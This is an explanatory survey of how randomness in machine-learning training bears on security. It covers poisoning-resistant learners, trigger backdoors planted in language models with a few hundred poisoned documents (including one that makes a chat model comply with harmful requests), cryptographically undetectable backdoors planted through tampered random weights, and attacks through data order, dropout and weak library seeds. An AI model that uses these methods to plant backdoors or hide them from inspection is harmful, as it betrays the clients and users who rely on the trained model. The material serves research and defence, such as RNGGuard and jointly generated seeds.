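Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any learner with private randomness has a counterpart that does equally well with public randomness. The counterpart uses its random bits as a threshold.

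Any learner that answers 0 or 1 can be converted into one whose only randomness is a single number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let p(S, x) be the probability that the original learner, trained on dataset S, answers 1 on input x. The new learner answers 1 if u ≤ p(S, x) and 0 otherwise. On any one dataset and input, the two learners answer 1 with the same probability.

Suppose the correct answer is 1. Let S* be the dataset with the lowest p(S′, x) among those the attacker can make. If u is above p(S*, x), then S* makes the learner answer 0 and the attacker wins. If u is at or below p(S*, x), it is also at or below p(S′, x) for every other dataset the attacker can make, so no attack works.

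S* is therefore the best choice for every u, so seeing u gives the attacker no advantage. The attacker wins with probability 1 − p(S*, x), the same as against the old learner with its bits hidden. If the correct answer is 0, the same argument holds with the highest p in place of the lowest.

This technique is called coupling because one random number links the learner's predictions on all possible datasets. It fixes the learner that samples 100 tosses. When the attacker changes 100 heads to tails, that learner's chance of predicting heads falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. The coupled version is wrong when u is above 0.42, which happens 58% of the time whether or not the attacker can see u.

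The result may seem to contradict the one about deterministic learners, since a learner whose random bits are known is a deterministic function of the data. The difference is in the timing. In the game, the attacker chooses the population before the learner draws r. If the attacker could first see that the threshold was 5,200, they could choose a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, and 100 changes would again fool the learner about 98% of the time. (An attacker who chooses r itself is a different problem, and the theorem doesn't cover it.)

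### Where the square root comes from

The random threshold makes the learner less accurate on clean data. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the best rule is to always predict heads, which has an error of 45%. The threshold learner predicts tails a quarter of the time, so its error is 47.5%.

Suppose the threshold, as a share of the tosses, is uniform between ½ − w and ½ + w. Ignoring chance variation in the count, the largest excess error over all coins is

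w/4 + η/(2w)

As the range widens, the loss on clean data, w/4, grows and the damage from the attack, η/(2w), shrinks. Their sum is smallest when w = √(2η), where it equals √(η/2). With η = 0.01, the best range is about 3,590 to 6,410 heads, and the excess error is at most 7.1 percentage points.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best possible excess error for a class of VC dimension d is of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor. Their learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to exp(−t × the rule's error on the training data). For a class of m rules, t = √(ln m/η). Poisoning changes each rule's error by at most η, and so its probability by at most a factor of e^(2tη). With two rules and η = 0.01, that factor is 1.18. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random sample to choose a finite set of representative rules.

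No learner can avoid the square-root dependence on η. In the coin problem, an accurate learner has to predict heads almost always when the coin's probability of heads is above ½ + √η, and tails almost always when it is below ½ − √η. Its chance of predicting heads must rise quickly somewhere between these thresholds, and the attacker chooses a coin whose probability of heads lies where the rise is steepest. More data doesn't help if the attacker still controls the same share of it. For any learner, there is a single population on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many dataset sizes.

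| Setting | Best learner of this kind | Error the attacker can force |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Deterministic or randomised | Order dη |
| Agnostic | Deterministic | Close to 100% on some populations |
| Agnostic | Randomised, with private or public bits | Best rule's error plus order √(dη) |

Leaving out constants, if d = 10 and one example in 100,000 is poisoned, dη is 0.01% and √(dη) is 1%.

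### Why ordinary network training is not covered

The theorem guarantees that a safe learner exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a company can safely publish its seed and train as usual. An ordinary network is more like the learner that samples 100 tosses. If its training is repeatable, an attacker who knows r and the rest of the data can test different poisons in advance and use one that makes this particular run fail.

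Building the coupled version of a network's training would take a lot of computation, because the learner requires p(S, x), the share of training runs that give each answer. Estimating this share with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 runs when the share is near one half.

The coupled learner would also be no safer than the original was with its bits hidden. For large networks, the theory gives no useful guarantee. The VC dimension of a network with millions of weights is typically in the millions or more, so dη can exceed 1 even if only one example in a million is poisoned. The constants are also loose. Chornomaz and colleagues bound the excess error by 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), which improves on random guessing only if dη is below about one millionth.

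The game also draws the test input at random, so its guarantees are averages over inputs. An attacker who could choose among many targets after seeing u would look for an input x for which p(S, x) is already close to u.

Experiments suggest that ordinary training randomness gives little protection. Gao and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Methods that were more accurate on clean data, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Adding dropout to the inputs, which makes training more random, did not help.

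### Poisoned documents across training seeds

The largest experiment to repeat poisoning across random seeds used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the theorists' game, the attacker instead targets a single test input.

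Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for this, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

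The experiment used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each of eight combinations of model size and data size, with three seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard amount of data.

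An attack that worked only half the time would still succeed in three runs out of three one time in eight. But all 48 runs with 250 or 500 documents succeeded, which suggests a success rate above about 94% if the runs are comparable. The seed probably matters most where the attack starts to work, somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues didn't test any numbers in between.

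The amount of clean data may matter so little because clean documents almost never contain the trigger. The attacker therefore supplies nearly all the examples of what follows the trigger, much like the attacker who relabels every copy of a rare input. The theory's dη explains the result less well. It would stay roughly constant if d and the amount of data both grew in proportion to the model, but Souly and colleagues also trained two of the model sizes on half and double the usual data. The attack worked about equally well despite the fourfold difference in η.

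The seed also determines the order of the data, and smaller experiments show that order can matter. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a public language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved versions and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the number of training steps with poisoned data matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. Results also varied more when they resumed from an early saved version with its original, higher learning rate.

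Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. A shuffle that places most of the poison early could therefore hurt the attacker. But with 250 poisoned documents in random positions, about 125 fall in the second half of training, give or take 8, so a new shuffle usually changes little.

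The attack also worked in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a chat model comply with harmful requests. Each result was the median of five runs. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The backdoors from pretraining may be less durable. Post-training removed them in the researchers' tests, but these used smaller models and a simpler procedure than a company would use.

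### Why certificates need repeatable training

The voting defence can also certify individual predictions. Gao and colleagues adapted it from Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. If a models vote for the winning label and b for the other one, then replacing up to

(a − b)/2 − 1

training examples cannot change the result, as Hanneke and colleagues show. With 5,000 votes against 2,000, the certificate covers 1,499 replacements. It says nothing about whether the label is correct.

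The argument depends on counting the parts of the data that an attacker could have touched and assuming that models trained on the other parts would vote the same way. A model retrained on an untouched part might vote differently with a new seed, or with the same seed on nondeterministic hardware. The defender therefore has to fix a seed for each part and use deterministic GPU settings. The seeds can be public, because knowing them doesn't let the attacker reach more parts.

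The bound of 42ηd on the average error still holds if each part gets its own random seed, as long as the data in one part can't affect the training of another. Only the guarantee about a particular prediction requires training to be exactly repeatable.

The split also has to be stable. If the defender cuts a list into consecutive parts, an attacker who can reorder the list could change every part at once. Gao and colleagues instead assign each example to a part using a hash, a function that turns the example's content into a seemingly random number. With hashing, replacing an example can affect two parts, the one the example leaves and the one its replacement joins, so the certificate covers only about half as many replacements.

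The main obstacle for large models is the small size of each part of the training data. Certifying a prediction against 250 replaced documents would require at least 502 models, even if all the models agreed and each replacement affected only one of them. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 502 models would leave each with about half a billion.

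## Backdoors and sabotage by whoever supplies the random numbers

A poisoning attacker changes the training data and leaves r alone, but a dishonest training company could use exactly the data and algorithm its client specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some simple networks this is enough to plant a backdoor that no practical inspection can find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The training company could later sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve it.

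### Two distributions of trained models

A backdoor in this sense consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key for it. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Undetectability compares two distributions of trained models. Let T be the distribution that honest training produces, with an honestly drawn r, and let B be the distribution that the dishonest company's training produces. An inspector is an algorithm A that examines a model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient A, the difference

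|Pr_{h∼B}[A(h) = 1] − Pr_{h∼T}[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, and a negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every c. So an inspector who raises the alarm on 3% of honest models will raise it on very nearly 3% of backdoored ones.

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access to the model, not the attacker's. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only query the model cannot distinguish the distributions of honest and backdoored models. It is white-box undetectable if even inspectors who have the architecture and every parameter cannot distinguish them. Under both definitions, backdoored models must be about as accurate as honest ones, because an efficient inspector could otherwise tell them apart by measuring accuracy on test data.

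### A key hidden in random features

The main white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

For each hidden unit i, the program draws a list gᵢ of independent numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a number bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. These draws are the part of r that the attacker controls.

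The dishonest company picks a secret key k, a list of numbers, most of them zero. It then draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, in which gᵢ · k is almost always very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. The company does everything else honestly. Someone with the key uses the backdoor by adding k to the input.

Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 for some unit. The unit outputs the cosine of a tenth of a turn, which is 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 2.5, adding k to the input increases the angle by two and a half turns, and the output becomes −0.81. The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign whatever the weights wᵢ are. The backdoor therefore works even if the client insists on training wᵢ with a method that resists adversarial examples. The proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero, because gᵢ · k is only approximately a half-integer.

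### Why seeing r and the weights doesn't help

An inspector who demands r receives the gᵢ and bᵢ, which were already in the network's weights. Honestly drawn gᵢ form a round cloud when plotted as points. The tampered ones form thin parallel layers perpendicular to k, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The tampered cloud still looks round from almost any other direction, so an inspector who doesn't know k would have to find the one direction that shows the layers.

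Telling the pancakes from the round cloud is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and they rely on that belief when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers.

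The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. If some inspector A could recognise the backdoored networks, anyone with vectors of unknown origin could use them as the gᵢ, train the output weights in the ordinary way and hand the network to A. A's answer would show whether the vectors were pancakes or a round cloud, contradicting the assumption that telling the two apart is infeasible.

This argument applies to an inspector who sees the random numbers, but not to one who demands the seed. If the client knows which standard generator the company should have used, the company must supply a seed from which that generator produces the tampered numbers. Suppose each gᵢ · k must lie within 0.1 of a half-integer. About 20% of honest draws meet this condition, so for a given key the chance that 1,200 honest draws all meet it is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰, and no search over seeds would find one that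 works. Regenerating the gᵢ from a seed also takes far less computing than repeating the training.

### What the key is worth

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 hidden units and a key with ten nonzero entries. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate, and an honestly trained one was 68.4% accurate. Adding the key to the inputs reversed 86.9% of the backdoored network's predictions. This rose to at least 99.8% when they drew the gᵢ so that gᵢ · k lay closer to half-integers.

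Six statistical tests, three on the random weights and three on the network's behaviour, found no difference between the backdoored network and an honest one. Collins and colleagues also found no difference between two honest networks. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a real backdoor, so the results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The cryptographic argument doesn't apply at this size either, because it concerns what happens as the key grows. A search for a key with ten nonzero entries might well succeed, and the researchers say that their chosen sizes have no established cryptographic security.

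A random key reversed 48.9% of predictions. The real key has a length of 2√10, or about 6.3. A random change of that length shifts the argument of a typical cosine by several full turns, so the new prediction is almost independent of the old one. Someone without the key who can query the network would therefore need only about two random tries to reverse a prediction. The real key's advantage is that it nearly always works the first time, without queries.

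Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same objection in general terms, noting that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform one who has it. Honestly trained networks of this kind must also have the weakness, because otherwise checking for it would reveal the backdoor. So the theorem shows that tampering with r can be undetectable, but in this network the tampering gives the company little advantage over other attackers.

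The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose layers are all trained, which include nearly all networks in practical use. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, but it too has a single random hidden layer. They leave open whether either backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out that the proof compares tampered weights with a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the weights in a pretrained network.

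### A backdoor made from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce new signatures, but anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signature belongs to a message.

The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer specified in the message, and otherwise it behaves as before. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm with only black-box access can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof does not cover inspectors who read the network itself, because they may recognise the added check.

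In the formula, this attacker changes the architecture and the trained model, so an honestly generated r would not prevent the attack. The backdoor is also harder for others to copy than the random-features one, where anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on every other input. A signature is valid only for its own message, so it can't be reused on an input that contains a different message.

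The signature backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight can affect at most one vote, so it never changes the output, and every gradient is zero. A client who fine-tuned such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

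### Backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the attack on r to deep networks. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the first layer must again be random and untrained. That layer must also compress the n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The company may train the later layers freely, as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. This rules out ordinary ReLU units, which erase all differences between negative numbers.

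The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Suppose a first-layer unit multiplies three inputs by 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 and adds the products. Raising the first input by 1 and lowering the other two by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, because 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0. The company's key is a list of changes, +1 or −1 for each input, that nearly cancel in all m units at once.

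An honestly sampled layer also has lists that cancel this well, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists. But finding one is as hard as the lattice problems behind modern cryptography. The company avoids the search by choosing the list first and then drawing the weights to fit it.

Honest layers contain such lists too, so the distribution of tampered weights is close to the honest one even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the two distributions is √(m/n), or 0.1 when n is 10,000 and m is 100. With a gap of 0.1 and half of all models backdoored, the best possible inspector would be right 55% of the time. This advantage is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient inspector can achieve one of about the same order.

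Unlike the key for random Fourier features, this key lets its owner bring outputs closer together than any efficient attacker without it could, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m). The backdoor matters more where changing an input by one is meaningful, such as one more missed payment on a loan application. In a photograph, moving every pixel by one brightness level shouldn't affect the output anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which the trainer reveals the key to prove who trained the network.

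Other extensions apply to more realistic networks by giving the attacker more than r. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that nobody can work out how it operates. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

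*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tested a related attack on standard image classifiers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% in a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94% to 91%, which might alert a client who knew what accuracy to expect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

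A client may be able to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three inputs looks random, so each answer is wrong about 15% of the time and the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

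A client can treat a suspect model in the same way. The client queries the model only on random inputs, never on the input of interest, and works out the answer it needs from the model's combined answers. An attacker who corrupted the model's answers on a few chosen inputs gains almost nothing, because the random queries will almost never hit those inputs. The client doesn't need to see the model's parameters or assume anything about how the company trained it.

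The method relies on the strong assumption that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For a linear function, for example, the answers at other points determine the answer at x. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a photograph shows a cat, so the method doesn't yet apply to most tasks that need a deep network.

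The 2022 paper had proposed another remedy, which is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a company that expects the noise can prepare a backdoor that needs larger changes, or corrupt the answers for all inputs close to one it cares about.

### Choosing the order of the data

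Planting an undetectable backdoor takes cryptography, but damaging a model through r can be much simpler. In the one-weight model, suppose the training data contain ten copies of A = (1, 1) and ten of B = (1, 0). If r puts the examples in random order, the final weight is below 0.4 about 40% of the time, and the filter then lets the attacker's input through. If an attacker instead chooses r to put all the B examples last, without changing the data or labels, the last ten updates each halve the weight, so it ends below 0.001 and the attack always works.

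Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on real networks in their 2021 paper *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. The attacker controls the order of the batches or of the examples within them, and can make batches unrepresentative of the dataset while still using every example once. According to Prabhu and colleagues' summary of the results, reordering can lower accuracy, slow training, undo earlier progress, and plant backdoors. An audit that checks only whether the training set is intact would not detect the attack.

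### Choosing which units to drop

*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) gives the attacker control of dropout alone. The attacker chooses which units to switch off but must switch off the usual share and leave the other outputs as the software specifies. Someone who logs the inputs and outputs of each operation would see nothing irregular, because any single choice of units could have occurred by chance.

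Making the choice predictable did little damage by itself. When dropout always removed the first half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 79.4%. Targeted choices did much more damage. The table shows averages over five training runs, except in the last row. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly, and precision is the share of pictures given the class's label that belong to the class.

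| What the attacker targeted | Dataset | Overall accuracy, honest → attacked | Effect on one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most active units | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 10.5% | The whole network is close to guessing |
| The most active units | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 1.0% | The whole network is close to guessing |
| Pictures of planes | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 74.4% | Recall for planes: 84.5% → 0% |
| Pictures of apples | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 59.7% | Recall for apples: 80.2% → 0% |
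| A bias towards "apple" | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 61.2% | Precision for apples: 81.7% → 47.1% |

The last attack would be the hardest to notice, since overall accuracy didn't fall. But its figures come from the best of five attacked runs, while the figures for honest runs are averages, so the attack's figures overstate what a typical attack achieves. Yuan and colleagues justify reporting the best run by noting that a real attacker could also train several times and deliver the most useful result. Such an attacker would be choosing among several draws of r as well as the units to drop.

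Testing each class separately would reveal most of this damage. The attacks also need a fairly high dropout rate. The first attack removes so much information because dropout switches off half of the units by default, and networks recovered much of their accuracy at lower rates. The attacks were tested only on dropout near the end of an image classifier.

### Random number generators in machine learning software

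An attacker can influence r without running the training, because the trainer gets random numbers from software that other people wrote, often several layers of it. Prabhu and colleagues examined the generators in popular machine learning libraries and found that the libraries have no common policy for choosing seeds and that some of the defaults are weak.

| Software | Weakness |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Takes its seed from the system clock on 32-bit Windows |
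| Keras | Uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | Picks the seed from only a billion values |
| JAX | Leaves the choice of seed entirely to the user |
| TensorFlow Privacy | Seeds some of its privacy noise from the system clock |
| Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch | Uses a generator without cryptographic security by default |

A generator is cryptographically secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from truly random bits. The backdoor in random features relies on the same kind of indistinguishability to stay hidden. Differentially private training needs a cryptographically secure generator to keep its noise secret. Of the libraries in the survey, only Opacus and IBM's Diffprivlib offered one, and the Opacus option depends on a package that nobody has updated since 2021.

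A predictable seed can be dangerous even if the attacker has no control over it. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them and may add noise for privacy. If the server takes its seed from a clock that counts microseconds, a participant who knows the starting time to within a ten-second window has only ten million seeds to try. With the right seed, the participant can compute the noise added in every round.

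An attacker who gets a malicious version of a library into someone's software can choose the random numbers used in training. Besides attacks on data order and dropout, Prabhu and colleagues list published attacks that plant backdoors through data augmentation or ruin training through the initial weights. Few of the libraries test statistically whether their random numbers follow the right distribution.

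### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to protect PyTorch users from these weaknesses. It searches the library's code for every function that depends on random numbers. In its static mode, it replaces insecure calls with calls to properly seeded generators while the program runs, using a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. In its dynamic mode, it also applies statistical tests to the numbers.

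One pass of a small image network through CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds with ordinary training, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. For differentially private training, static mode added 16.5% to the time, while testing all the numbers made training roughly seven to ten times as long, depending on the measurement. With only every tenth sequence tested, alongside the training, it took about twice the normal time (108 seconds against 55).

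The statistical tests can catch crude tampering. The tool detected the change when the researchers replaced a function that drew initial weights from a normal distribution with one that drew them from a uniform distribution. But one of its two tests is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the numbers with the distribution they should follow, and Collins and colleagues found that their backdoored weights passed it. Against an attacker who uses cryptography, controlling the source of the numbers is therefore much more useful than testing them, and it takes less time.

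RNGGuard protects an honest engineer from a faulty or malicious library, but it can't protect a client from a dishonest training company, because the company could choose not to run it.

### Generating r jointly

For that situation, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the company from choosing the random numbers r. The client can supply them, the company can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together.

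The company and the client can generate r jointly by adding two numbers. The company picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it, which fixes the number without revealing it. The client then announces its own random number, the company reveals the first one, and they add the two and drop any overflow. With single digits, 7 and 5 would give 2. The result is random if either side chose at random. The company could still work out the result and then refuse to reveal its number, so the client shouldn't let it keep restarting until it gets an r it likes.

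The two sides need to agree only on a short seed, which a cryptographically secure generator can expand into all of r. They should agree on it after the company has committed to the data, the architecture and the training code. Otherwise the company could adapt these to r, like a poisoning attacker who sees the learner's random bits. The seed also has to determine the output of every random number generator the program uses.

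If the company uses the agreed seed, it can't plant either of the backdoors that depend on tampered random weights. In the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, keys would still exist, but nobody would know one. The attacks on data order and dropout would also fail. The client still has to make sure that the company used the seed, either by checking the run or by demanding a cryptographic proof, which takes considerably more computing to produce than the training itself.

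Choosing the training randomness r honestly does not protect against poisoned data or a signature check added to the network. It also does not protect a client who hires the company for its expertise and lets it design the architecture and training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this last case much harder and leave it open.

If training uses differential privacy, the noise has to stay secret, so the company would have to withhold that part of r and still prove that it came from the agreed source.

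## Repeating a training run to copy or check a model

A client who doubts that a training company used the agreed data and random numbers can repeat the training and compare the results. A thief can also repeat the training to copy a model whose parameters are secret. Both need a second run of h = train(H, X, Y, r) to return the same h or a close match. On ordinary GPUs, matching seeds don't guarantee this, as the reruns of small language models showed.

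### How much rounding alone changes

Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen measured the effect in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. For each source of randomness, they trained ResNet-14, a small image network, 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying that source and fixing the others. To isolate rounding, they fixed every seed and let cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, add numbers in whatever order was fastest. In one test, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

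| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test pictures on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 points | 10.6% |
| All initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Everything, including augmentation | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Rounding changed about as many predictions as a new set of initial weights did. The second row suggests that this is because training magnifies any difference between runs, so the original size of the difference hardly matters. With rounding under control, Summers and Dinneen changed the last binary digit of a single weight. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, before both ended near 90%. In a network with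 no hidden layer, however, the same change altered no test predictions.

Average accuracy barely moves because the changes on individual pictures cancel. If two runs disagree on 1,050 of 10,000 test pictures (10.5%), and a coin flip decides which network is right each time, their scores will typically differ by √1,050, or about 32 pictures (0.32 percentage points). The measured standard deviation of 0.22 points implies a typical difference of 0.22 × √2, or 0.31 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* likewise finds that assuming independent errors is enough to reproduce the spread of accuracy across runs.

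Larger networks show the same pattern. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports training ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times with the same seed. Accuracy was 76.60% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, yet two runs disagreed on 14.68% of pictures. With new seeds and no rounding differences, two runs disagreed on 14.89%. For most of the other networks, new seeds changed more predictions than rounding differences did.

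The changes between runs are larger for some groups than others. Zhuang and colleagues also trained a network to detect an attribute in photographs of celebrities, this time letting both seeds and rounding vary. The rate at which it missed the attribute varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for the whole dataset. Men with the attribute made up only 0.8% of the training pictures.

### Early and late differences

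Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when in training a small difference matters. They made training fully deterministic, paused it at a chosen step, copied the network and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training with identical batches and random numbers.

To compare the two finished networks, they gradually blended one set of weights into the other and measured how far the loss rose along the way. This rise is called the loss barrier. For a single weight w with the loss (w² − 1)², the loss is 0 at both w = −1 and w = 1 but 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. Two networks with no barrier between them lie in the same valley of the loss.

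On CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights left any barrier. Matching the hidden units of the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its units reordered.

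Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let them differ, the final accuracies still varied almost as much. But they kept the randomness for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then removed all further noise. The studies also used different measures, and two networks in the same valley can still classify individual pictures differently.

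Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. This fits the finding that repeating post-training gives nearly the same jailbreak profile, while repeating pretraining does not. But more pretraining did not always improve stability. On two of the language tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, the most pretrained version of the language model BERT had the largest barriers.

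Their fine-tuned language models also showed little or no correlation between the distance between two sets of weights and the barrier between them. This is evidence against using the distance between two models' weights to judge whether they behave alike.

### When someone else can influence the order

An attacker can sometimes influence the order of the additions. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) trained 100 copies of a network that classifies the items in a linked dataset, all with the same initial weights and seeds. The copies classified 405 of 500 test items correctly on average. The standard deviation was 9 items, or 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment, though the test set was 20 times smaller.

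They then ran each trained network 10,000 times on the same items. The average stayed at 405, but some items close to the boundary between two classes occasionally changed label. An attacker who ran matrix multiplications on the same GPU could make these changes much more frequent by choosing the size of the matrices. The researchers counted an attack on an item as successful if the network misclassified the item in at least 75% of 1,000 repeats.

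The damage was small: the average fell from 405 to 403 on ordinary inputs, and by at most 13 items on inputs that another attack had already altered. The attack also acts on a finished model rather than on training. But cloud customers often share chips, so a stranger may be able to influence the order of additions and, through it, the result.

### Copying a model by retraining

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals in stealing a classifier. One is accuracy, which a thief needs in order to sell access to the copy. The other is fidelity, measured as the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label. Fidelity matters to an attacker who uses the copy to prepare adversarial examples, because the copy needs to make the same mistakes as the target.

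One experiment tested the limit of copying a model by retraining. The attacker knew the exact training setup, and only the randomness varied. The models were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and each run was repeated ten times. The table shows agreement on three kinds of input.

| Randomness shared with the target | Test pictures | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
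| Initial weights and batches | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Batches only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Knowing both seeds gave the attacker an advantage of 0.3 percentage points on test images and a larger one on unusual inputs. Knowing only one seed was no better than knowing neither.

The target labelled about 90% of test pictures correctly, and the copies agreed with it on 93.4%. The copies must therefore have made the same mistake as the target on at least 3.4% of the pictures. So retraining reproduced at least a third of the target's errors without any knowledge of r.

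Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement in the first row to GPU nondeterminism. But their copies learned from labels that the target supplied. If those labels differed from the ones the target was trained on, the attacker was evaluating the training function with a different Y and would not have reproduced the target even on fully deterministic hardware.

The 2019 paper concludes that an attacker with the exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats the figure as the maximum reached in such a study. The figure is better read as a result for one dataset. In the 2019 paper, copies of a classifier for photographed house numbers reached 97.6% fidelity because the target was rarely wrong or unsure.

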